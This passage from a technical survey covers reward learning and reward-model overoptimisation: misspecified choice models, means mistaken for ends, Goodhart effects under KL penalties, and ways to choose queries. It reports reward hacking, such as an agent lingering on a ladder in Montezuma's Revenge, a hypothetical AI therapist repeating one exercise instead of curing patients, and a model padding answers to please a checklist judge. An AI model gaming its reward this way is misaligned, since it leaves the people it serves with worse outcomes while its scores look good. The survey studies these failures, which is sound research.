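Skalse and Abate characterise exactly which wrong models are safe when data are unlimited. Two reward functions are equivalent here if they rank all policies in the same order. Provided that a model would be safe if it were correct, it is safe when wrong if and only if the person always behaves exactly as it predicts for some reward function equivalent to the person's own.

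Suppose the observer uses Ramachandran and Amir's choice model, often called Boltzmann rationality. If a person is twice as reliable as the observer assumes, they behave as though all their rewards were doubled. Doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies, so the mistake is harmless.

If the observer can't rule out any reward functions in advance, the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong level of reliability, though that level may vary with what the person values. This is because equivalent reward functions can differ only in scale, by potential shaping, or in how reward divides among possible next states, and the last two changes don't affect the model's predictions. The wrong discount factor in the button example also preserved the ranking, but only because the observer assumed that reward depended on the state alone.

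This test doesn't distinguish a slight change in the ranking from a complete reversal. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between reward functions. It first replaces each function with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping and by how reward is divided among next states. It then rescales both replacements to length 1 and halves the distance between them. The result is 0 when the rankings agree and 1 when the two rescaled functions are opposites. Skalse and Abate conclude that, by this measure, very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

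Skalse and Abate's result is more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues' partly because the two papers measure error differently. Rewards of 0 and 0.01 for the two states are numerically very close to rewards of 0.01 and 0, but they favour opposite states. Skalse and Abate also object that most real problems have no unique best fit, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity is typical. Hong and colleagues' bound is useful when the error it allows is small compared with the strength of the person's preferences. For example, an error of 0.47 can reverse a preference of strength 0.1 but not one of strength 1.

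The observer can also be wrong about which options the person had. Someone who takes the train, for instance, may not have known that there was a flight. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic.

### Reward so far or expected future

Preference learning faces a similar problem when people compare partial trajectories, or short clips of behaviour. The model that Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017 scores each clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that people also consider what will probably happen next. A chess player who cares only about winning may prefer a clip in which they capture the opponent's queen, even if neither clip shows the end of the game.

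Their alternative, the bootstrapped return, adds the future reward that the person expects after the clip ends:

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T).

Here V(s_T) is the person's own, possibly mistaken, estimate of how good the final state is. In one example, a robot loses 1 for each step on its way to a treasure. In the first of two clips, it loses 1 and ends at the left edge of a grid. In the second, it loses 2 and ends closer to the treasure. Judged by partial return, the first clip is better. A person would probably prefer the second, unless they believed that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right, near the treasure.

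If people choose this way, fitting the partial return can reverse a preference. Suppose action a has reward 0 and action b has reward 0.5, but the clip with a ends in a state the person values at 1, and the clip with b ends in one they value at −1. The bootstrapped returns are 1 and −0.5, so under the Bradley–Terry model the person chooses the clip with a 82% of the time. If this pair appears often enough in the data, the fitted reward is higher for a than for b, and further comparisons of the same pair reinforce the error.

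A third model scores clips by cumulative advantage, which adds up how much worse each action is than the best one available. Marklund and Van Roy compare the results for each combination of real and assumed behaviour, given unlimited data and full knowledge of how the environment works. "Yes" means the learned reward matches the person's preferences.

| How the person really chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
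|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped model does best because it estimates V separately from the reward, so the person's beliefs about the future don't distort the estimated reward. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works even if those beliefs are false. Their theorem assumes that some reward function represents the person's preferences over infinite futures, and that the person judges every clip by imagining the same process continuing from its final state. It also assumes that where this imagined process starts doesn't affect how often each state occurs in the long run.

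A test of the method used a 5 × 5 grid and two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One of them wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. From about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips, the learner recovered nearly the same reward from both people, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when expected future reward (V) had more influence on the choices, and faster when both clips ended in the same state, because V then cancels out.

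The simulated people followed the bootstrapped model exactly, so the experiment doesn't show that real people do. The evidence that they do is indirect. Christiano and colleagues found that reward functions fitted with the partial return gave credit for rewards that people were only anticipating. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, adds that a person may think of the situation in different terms from those the learner uses, so the learner may also have to work out which states the person's rewards apply to.

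### Means mistaken for ends

A learner that confuses expected future reward with present reward treats means as ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and wants to be healthy.

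It might seem that rewarding useful steps would merely encourage a machine to do the task as a person would. Marklund and colleagues show that it can produce the worst possible behaviour, using an example with three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0, and an attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε.
- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The machine can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
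- The terminal goal has a large reward M, after which the machine returns to the common state.

Let ε be 0.01 and M be 20. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns −1 per step, the lowest average possible. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal 1 instead of −1. Under this reward, the full cycle earns 21/102, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step, so a machine that maximises the learned reward will stay there forever.

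More generally, suppose the learned reward is a weighted average of the true reward and the long-run value of each state. Marklund and colleagues prove that, for any fixed positive weight on value, however small, the machine gets stuck in this way if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

The usual fitting method can even learn value alone. Suppose people choose by bootstrapped return, and each comparison shows two single steps from the same state. The reward for the starting state cancels, so the two steps differ only in the value of the states where they end. A learner that assumes partial return treats this difference as a difference in reward. If the comparisons link all the states, with unlimited data it learns each state's value plus a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, any M above about 1.01 is then enough to trap the machine. With longer clips, the learner recovers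 a mixture of reward and value.

Potential shaping also rewards progress, but it avoids this problem because it offsets the bonus for reaching a state with a penalty for leaving it. When a learned reward equals a state's value, the machine receives that reward again at every step it stays there.

Marklund and colleagues find the same pattern in experiments by Ibarz and colleagues on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and the learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder. The agent stayed at the top rung and never finished the level. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learns from transcripts of good treatment. Therapists often first ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute. If the learned reward gives credit for this step, and a cured patient stops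 coming, the AI could earn more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely than by curing the patient.

The proofs that a machine gets trapped cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real learned rewards are exact weighted averages of reward and value. They expect similar failures where rewarding states are hard to revisit, but the states leading to them are easy to revisit and give much less reward than average.

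## What happens when the estimate is optimised

A machine that acts on an estimated utility function chooses the options with the highest estimates. Some of those options are good, and others only look good because their estimates are too high. Searching through more options turns up more of both, so the true value of the machine's choice may rise, level off or fall.

### From estimation error to regret

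The first section showed that regret is at most 2ε if the estimate of every option's expected utility is within ε of the truth. A sample of judgements rarely supports such a strong guarantee, because it usually limits only the average error over the data. But regret depends on the errors for just two policies. Let V(π) be the true expected utility of policy π and V̂(π) its estimate. Let π* be the best available policy and π̂ the one with the highest estimate. Then

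V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher estimate than π̂. Regret is therefore at most the amount by which the estimate underrates the best policy plus the amount by which it overrates π̂.

To relate these errors to the data, let μ(y) be the frequency of outcome y in the data and e(y) the size of the estimate's error there. The coverage coefficient C is the largest value of π(y)/μ(y), so

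mean error under π = Σ π(y)e(y) = Σ [π(y)/μ(y)] μ(y)e(y) ≤ C × mean error on the data.

A simple way to optimise a language model's answers is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. An answer can be kept only if at least one of the n draws produces it, so no answer becomes more than n times as frequent as in a single draw. If the data came from the same language model and the mean error on them is 0.05, the mean error on best-of-16 answers is at most 16 × 0.05 = 0.8. With a coefficient of 1,000 the bound is 50, which is useless if utilities lie between 0 and 1. The coefficient is infinite if a policy chooses outcomes that never appear in the data, such as 30 units in the running example.

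The bound is somewhat pessimistic. Suppose that 5% of answers have a utility of 0 but an estimated utility of 1, and that the estimate is correct for all the others, which have utilities below 1. The mean error is again 0.05. The probability that at least one of 16 answers is worthless is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%, and a worthless answer is then selected. The mean error after selection is therefore 0.56, the largest possible for 16 answers with this mean error and utilities between 0 and 1. With 100 answers, it rises to 0.99.

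Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no method of choosing answers can avoid this problem entirely. They define ε as the reward model's root-mean-square error over answers from the base model (the language model before any optimisation). They define coverage, C, as the ratio of an answer's probability under the best policy to its probability under the base model, averaged over the best policy's answers. For any method, and any C from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows, the regret is at least ¼√C × ε in some case.

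For example, suppose the best policy always gives one perfect answer, which the base model gives once in 400 attempts. Then C is 400, and if ε is 0.05, the worst-case regret at that coverage is at least 0.25. A reward model that scored the perfect answer 0 instead of 1 and got everything else right would have a root mean square error of only 0.05.

### Selecting for error

Even if estimates have no overall bias, the options with the highest estimates are overrated on average. Suppose each option's estimate is its true value plus an independent error, and true values and errors are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. With 1,000 options, the highest estimate is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, or about 4.6.

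The true values and the errors have the same variance, so on average each contributes half of the winner's estimated value of about 4.6. The winner's true value is therefore about 2.3. The best of the 1,000 options has a true value of about 3.2, so the regret is about 0.9. Checking the estimate on randomly chosen options would not reveal that the winner is overestimated, because their errors average zero.

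Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When truth and error are independent, normal and centred on zero,

expected true value = estimate × Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(error)).

If the error's variance were 4 instead of 1, the winning estimate would be about 7.2 and its true value only 1.4.

With this kind of error, searching more options still helps. When both variances equal 1, the highest estimate among a million options is about 6.9, and the option with that estimate has a true value of about 3.4.

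### Heavy-tailed error and the KL penalty

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually try to keep it close to the base model, where they expect the reward model to be more accurate. They do this by subtracting a KL penalty, so that training maximises

average estimated reward − β × KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

Here π₀ is the base model, π is the model in training and β sets the strength of the penalty. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 when n is 1,000.

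The KL divergence can be small even when the coverage coefficient is large, because the divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, while the coefficient is the largest ratio. Suppose the base model gives a certain answer once in a million attempts, and training raises that to once in a thousand. The coefficient is 1,000, but the KL divergence can be as low as 0.006. If the reward model overrates that answer by 10,000, the average estimated reward rises by about 10, though the mean error on the base model's answers may be only 0.01.

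Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the estimated reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε > 0, a policy can exploit the reward model to get an average estimated reward above M with a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. A reward is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0, the probability of a value above x eventually exceeds e^(−tx) as x grows.

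One can build such a policy by raising the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t. Rewards above t then contribute at least c to the average. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. Raising the probability of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds at least 10 to the average and requires a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the probability of an error above a million to 1 in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but requires a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the tail were lighter, with probability e^(−x), the same two changes would require KL divergences of about 9.9 and 10.0.

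If true utility is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the base model must have almost the same average utility. The estimated reward can therefore grow without limit while the gain in true utility approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

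They find the same pattern when a machine picks at random among options whose estimates exceed a threshold. The table shows the average true value of an option picked this way when true values follow a standard normal distribution and the error is independent.

| Threshold for the estimate | Normal error | Error exceeds x with probability e^(−x) | Error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
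| 5 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

In the last column, a higher threshold makes the result worse, because a very high estimate is much more likely to come from one extreme error than from an extreme true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true gain goes to zero in the limit for most heavy-tailed errors, as long as true utility has a sufficiently lighter tail. They also prove that the true value grows without limit if utility has no upper bound and the error's tail falls faster than any exponential.

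The middle column lies on the border between these results. It also shows that another of their theorems needs a stricter condition. They state that if the error is independent and light-tailed and utility is unbounded, weakening the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. Their definition of "light-tailed" includes e^(−x), but with that error and normally distributed true values, the gain stays below 1 whenever the penalty is strong enough for a best policy to exist.

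Light-tailed error does not ensure that harder selection keeps helping if the error depends on the true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values are standard normal. Options worth between −1 and 1 have a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all others have no error. The error averages zero at every true value, yet nearly all the very high estimates belong to mediocre options. As the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the options that pass approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because options worth nearly 1 need slightly less error to pass. Their conclusion that harder selection stops helping still holds.

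These proofs show that bad policies exist, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on the training process, and that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the catastrophic case. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The rewards for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked approximately normal, but for one of the reward models it was unclear whether the rewards for random strings of tokens were heavy-tailed.

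They then searched for a text with an unusually high reward. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce it. Producing it 1% of the time would mean a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This suggests that these reward models did not have heavy-tailed error, but the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

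### The overoptimisation experiments of 2022

Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, measured how true reward changes as optimisation continues. They call it overoptimisation when the true reward falls. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. They used these scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised a language model against each of these proxies.

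The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, two formulas fit the gold reward well:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. For example, in best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which requires choosing among about 1,400 answers. It returns to its starting level when d is 5. Halving β doubles both the peak and the distance at which it occurs.

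Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so its success at larger n was a real prediction. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the starting point, so it can't be right very close to that point.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the loss in α mainly to ordinary selection for error, as in the example with normal distributions. Such selection alone could not make the gold reward fall. The paper attributes β mostly to answers, such as unusually long ones, that move outside the region where the proxy learned what people prefer.

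Larger proxies did better. In best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same and β fell. More comparisons also gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the effect of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted preferences barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement.

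A larger language model started with a higher gold reward, so it gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's. The KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward at a given divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

The experiment measures only the gap between a proxy and the model that labelled its data. It leaves out any gap between those labels and what people want, so optimising against real human judgements could go wrong in other ways too.

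### Measurements since then

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve for methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fit how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers, and its error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

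*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that the true reward can rise and then fall as the estimate is optimised, but it can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then improve. The pattern depends on how the errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

Researchers don't need a second model to stand in for the truth when they can check a task's answers. Huang and colleagues used an open reward model to run best-of-n on a set of school mathematics problems. As n increased, accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising.

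*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports overoptimisation against written criteria. A small language model judged which items on a checklist an answer satisfied, and its verdicts provided the reward. Every 20 training steps, the researchers tested the current model on questions from a different source and had both the small judge and a stronger one grade the answers.

On medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model learned easy ways to satisfy generic checklist items such as "well-organized", for instance by opening every answer with a summary. Removing a random part of each checklist at every step reduced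 the decline on science questions, but both versions tested still lost more than 16 points from their peaks.

The stronger judge is also a model, so its scores can be wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the judge could not produce a falling curve. They acknowledge that its errors might have changed as the answers changed, although the specific criteria on which the judges disagreed also suggested shortcuts.

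None of these experiments gives a formula for how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, but *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In this formula, the largest gain with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

Their theory assumes that the utilities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The gain over the base model is then at most

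σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Two limits produce this formula. The first comes from the KL divergence. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by g standard deviations requires a divergence of at least g²/2, so the gain is at most σ√(2K). The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. On average, 2pM of those answers are relevant, and the policy can't do better than pick the best of them.

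If every answer is relevant to every prompt, the limit from the data is 3.8σ with 600 comparisons and 5.2σ with 300,000. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit by only 37%. The formula also suggests increasing K in line with log(pM). The KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, so under this rule n should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for the human. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so this test can't distinguish the two. Lines in √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. With larger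 proxies and noise-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better than the other three.

The researchers added data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the result may not apply to collecting more comparisons for the same prompts. They also found each peak by looking at the gold reward. A developer who has only the proxy's scores can't tell when the peak has passed and would need fresh human judgements to find it.

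The theory also leaves out how reward models extrapolate. It treats utilities as independent, so comparing two answers provides no information about any others. A real reward model uses its comparisons to score new answers, which can raise the gain above this limit or produce confident errors. In the theory, the optimal policy stops improving once it has used up its data but never gets worse, so the theory describes the peak gain but not the decline after it.

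### Reward shift and new comparisons

As training changes a model's answers, comparisons of its earlier answers become less relevant. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound how far this can mislead a developer. They consider the score that a developer measures for an assistant, which is the estimated reward minus the KL penalty, and compare it with the score that the true reward would give. The difference is at most the sum of three terms:

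- Sampling error, because the developer tests only n prompts with k answers each.
- Reward-shift error, because the reward model is imperfect and the assistant's prompts and answers differ from those in the comparisons.
- Clipping error, because developers estimate the KL penalty from the logarithm of the probability ratio for each answer, and often cap extreme values at ±τ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the sampling error is at most

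(1 + 2βτ)(√(log(4/δ)/2n) + √(log(4/δ)/2nk)).

For β = 0.1, τ = 5, δ = 0.05 and four answers to each of 1,000 prompts, this is 0.14. With 100,000 prompts, it falls to 0.014. Raising the cap increases the sampling error but reduces the clipping error, which does not shrink with more prompts.

More test prompts don't reduce the reward-shift error either. It is at most C₂√L, where L is the reward model's mean squared error on the distribution that supplied the comparisons. C₂ is a second kind of coverage coefficient, the root mean square of the ratio of an answer's current frequency to its frequency in that distribution. If √L is 0.05 and C₂ is 10, the bound is 0.5.

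Using the root mean square of the ratio, C₂, instead of its largest value can give a tighter bound. For best-of-16, C₂ is at most 2.9. In the earlier example, where 5% of answers are worthless but have an estimate of 1, √L is 0.22, so the bound is 0.64, compared with 0.8 using the largest ratio and an actual error of 0.56.

Tang and colleagues also show that C₂ is at most the product of one coefficient for prompts and another for answers. If 20% of users' questions are medical but only 2% of the questions in the comparisons were, the coefficient for prompts is about 1.6, even if the assistant's answers haven't changed. Collecting more comparisons with the same mix of questions wouldn't lower this coefficient, but matching the mix to users' questions would reduce it to 1.

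New preference data can therefore help in two ways. More comparisons of the same kind can reduce L by making the reward model more accurate where it already has data. Comparisons of the current assistant's answers to the kinds of question users now ask can reduce C₂. If √L is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, having four times as many of the same kind would cut the reward-shift term in the example from 0.5 to 0.25. Reducing C₂ from 10 to 2 would cut it to 0.1, provided the reward model is as accurate on the new mixture as on the old one. Tang and colleagues don't derive a rule for dividing a budget between the two kinds of data.

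Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also suggests that fresh comparisons help. Suppose a developer splits training into k rounds of equal distance and trains a new reward model at the start of each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward rises by βd log k, so four rounds would add about 1.4βd. Retraining reduces the loss from answers drifting away from the data, but not the loss from ordinary selection for error. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short.

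Developers can't calculate Tang and colleagues' reward-shift term directly, because they usually can't work out the reward model's squared error from comparisons. The bound also requires rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite coverage coefficient, so it gives no guarantee if utility has no upper limit or if the assistant starts giving answers that could never have appeared in the comparisons.

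## Choosing further judgements and testing the estimate

An observer who can choose the next question needs far fewer answers than one who can't. In the running example, u(8) depends on the chance of winning 10 units that would make the person indifferent between the gamble and a certain 8 units. Suppose the person never errs. The observer first offers a 50% chance, and then always offers the chance halfway between the highest one refused and the lowest one accepted. Six answers place the indifference point between 89.1% and 90.6%, which gives u(8) to within 0.04. If the chances were offered at random, the observer would need about 370 answers for a similar guarantee.

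### Questions that halve the uncertainty

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same halving to IRL. The person has an unknown reward between −1 and 1 in each state, and each task adds a known reward. For a self-driving car, the unknown part might cover courtesy to other drivers and the known part might reward parking. The machine designs tasks in which the person, starting from any state, can either stay there for ever or move to a reference state worth 0. If they stay in a state where the task adds R, their own reward for that state is at least −R; if they leave, it is at most −R. Each demonstration can halve the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so seven demonstrations determine all the rewards to within 0.01, however many states there are.

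Choosing tasks freely also removes the ambiguity that a single environment leaves. But the machine must be able to arrange any environment and give rewards in the person's own units, and money is not measured in those units. The method also has no protection against mistakes. Suppose a state is worth 0.3 and the person wrongly leaves it in the first task, where R is 0. The search is then limited to values below 0, so its estimate ends near 0.

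Such mistakes are most likely when the two options are almost equally good, and the halving method leads to such pairs. Under Bradley–Terry, an option whose utility is higher by 0.01 wins only 50.25% of the time, and it takes 40,000 repetitions to reduce the standard error of the win rate to that 0.25-point margin. Questions about nearly equal options are still the most informative to ask a person whose answers are noisy, but the error then falls at the usual 1/√n rate.

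Amin and colleagues also consider a machine that must take tasks as they come. It keeps an ellipsoid of reward functions that could be the person's and acts on the one at the centre. If its policy loses more than ε, the person demonstrates a better one. The central reward function had ranked these two policies the wrong way round, so the machine can discard half the ellipsoid and fit a smaller one around the rest. With d unknown weights, it makes at most

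2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,065. No method can guarantee fewer than the order of d log(1/ε).

This bound limits the total number of mistakes but not when they occur. If every task is the same, the machine copies the first demonstration and makes no more mistakes, without learning anything more about the reward. A new kind of task could still lead it to make a mistake years later. The bound also counts only the mistakes that the person notices. Amin and colleagues suggest that a flaw nobody notices should not count as a mistake, but this is harder to accept when the machine plans better than the person checking it.

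### Decisions under uncertainty

People also reveal their preferences in decisions that no observer arranged, but some decisions reveal much more than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Suppose needless treatment has a loss of c and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q given the evidence, the expected loss is (1 − q)c for treating and q(1 − c) for not treating, so the doctor should treat when q is at least c. A doctor with c = 0.2 considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as needless treatment, and treats anyone whose risk is 20% or more.

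Patients with conclusive test results reveal nothing about c, because doctors with any value of c between 0 and 1 would treat them in the same way. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm can recover c from such cases. Borderline patients are the informative ones. The estimate is within ε once the sample includes a patient on each side of the threshold whose risk is within ε of c. With probability at least 1 − δ, this takes no more than

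log(2/δ)/(pε)

decisions, where p is roughly the density of patients near the threshold. If all levels of risk are equally common, p is 1, and 369 decisions give c to within 0.01 with 95% probability. This is also the calculation behind the random offers in the running example. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to 3,690.

The same bound applies if the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate and the observer knows this, because the observer can recalculate each patient's risk from those two readings. If the observer doesn't know which readings the doctor ignores, the number of decisions needed can grow as 1/ε², and the guarantee requires a further technical condition. Neither result contradicts Mindermann and Armstrong's impossibility result, because the observer has assumed what kind of mistake the doctor makes.

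The method also assumes that the doctor and the observer agree about the probabilities. If a doctor with c = 0.2 overestimates every risk by 10 percentage points, they will treat patients whose true risk is 10%, and the observer will infer that c is 0.1.

### Exploring an unfamiliar environment

An observer who doesn't know how the environment responds to actions can misread even a perfect demonstration. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an expert recommends the path to a carrot. The expert may prefer the carrot to the treasure at the end of another path, or may know that the treasure is very hard to reach. The observer has to explore the paths to find out.

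Their algorithm, AceIRL, alternates between exploring and updating its estimates:

1. From the visits so far, estimate the transition probabilities and the expert's policy, and calculate a margin of error for each reward. The margin shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits.
2. Keep only the policies that could still be the best, judging by the reward inferred so far.
3. Work out which way of exploring should most reduce the uncertainty about those policies.
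4. Explore that way for a batch of episodes, recording what the expert would do in each state, and stop once the possible loss in value is small enough.

When AceIRL stops, with high probability every reward function that truly explains the expert's behaviour has a counterpart in the estimated set, and acting on that counterpart loses at most ε. Every function in the estimated set is also a counterpart of some true explanation. In the worst case, AceIRL needs about the same order of samples as Lindner and colleagues derive for an observer who can query any state directly. It can need fewer if the best actions are clearly better than the alternatives.

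In a simulation with four paths, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to bring regret below 0.4, on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Random exploration needed about 17,800. A simpler version of AceIRL that explored where uncertainty was greatest needed 24,200, partly because it also investigated policies that could not be best. An observer who could query any state directly needed 1,900. In small random environments, AceIRL and random exploration needed almost the same number of samples (21 and 22), so planning the exploration helps mainly when the informative states are hard to reach.

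### Margin and connectivity

In preference learning, the designer chooses which pairs of options people compare. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) identify two properties that determine how well the resulting estimate ranks other pairs. One is the margin, the true gap in utility between the two options in a pair. If the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the margin, the estimate ranks the pair correctly.

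The other property, connectivity, measures how well the compared pairs constrain the estimate on the options where it will be used. For two candidate utility functions f and g, calculate

(mean squared difference between f's gaps and g's gaps on the compared pairs) / (variance of f − g over the test options).

Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio over all f and g. If it is close to zero, two functions can agree on almost every comparison in the data and still disagree about the test options.

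In the earlier train example, the two journeys in each pair differ by 1 unit of speed and by 0.1 units of comfort in either direction. If speed and comfort vary independently among the test journeys, each with variance 1, then two functions that differ only in their weight on comfort have a ratio of 0.1²/1 = 0.01, which is the connectivity. If price also varies among the test journeys but never between the two journeys in a pair, the connectivity is zero.

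Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry model is true and the class of functions includes the true utility, the mean squared error in the predicted gaps on test pairs is at most of order

(1/λ)(1/c)(complexity + M√(log(2/δ)/n)),

where λ is the connectivity and n is the number of comparisons. The complexity term measures how well the class of functions could fit random noise. The constants c and M depend on a limit on the size of the scores, so the bound doesn't cover utilities without one.

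The bound is 100 times as large with a connectivity of 0.01 as with a connectivity of 1. If the complexity term also falls as 1/√n, offsetting this increase takes 10,000 times as many comparisons. The earlier calculation for train journeys with known features required only 100 times as many, so this more general bound may be loose.

The error and the margin together give a lower bound on accuracy. Suppose the mean squared error is 0.01 and 90% of the test pairs have a true gap of at least 0.5. The error can exceed 0.5 in at most 0.01/0.5² = 4% of pairs, so the estimate ranks at least 86% of pairs correctly.

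In simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, and sometimes poor even when it was high. Pukdee and colleagues also chose the rejected options to raise connectivity. This improved accuracy when the margins were large, but not when they were too small for the learner to detect.

Both of these results assume the Bradley–Terry model. The model holds if, for each prompt, the data collector draws the preferred and rejected answers independently, but it may fail if the preferred answer is an edited version of the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the model fails, a Bradley–Terry fit with unlimited data finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice frequencies in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

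Those weights can decide the ranking. Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the fit gives the three options equal utilities. If the data contain only the first two pairs, the fitted utilities of A, B and C are about 2, 1 and 0, and the model predicts that A beats C 88% of the time, although the true figure is 27%. If the data contain only the last two pairs, the fit ranks A last instead of first.

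Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem by simulating people who follow the model and people who don't, with the same best-fitting utilities for both groups. With 131,072 comparisons, the estimated utilities were close to those best-fitting values for both groups. But the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the people who followed the model and 6.6 for those who didn't.

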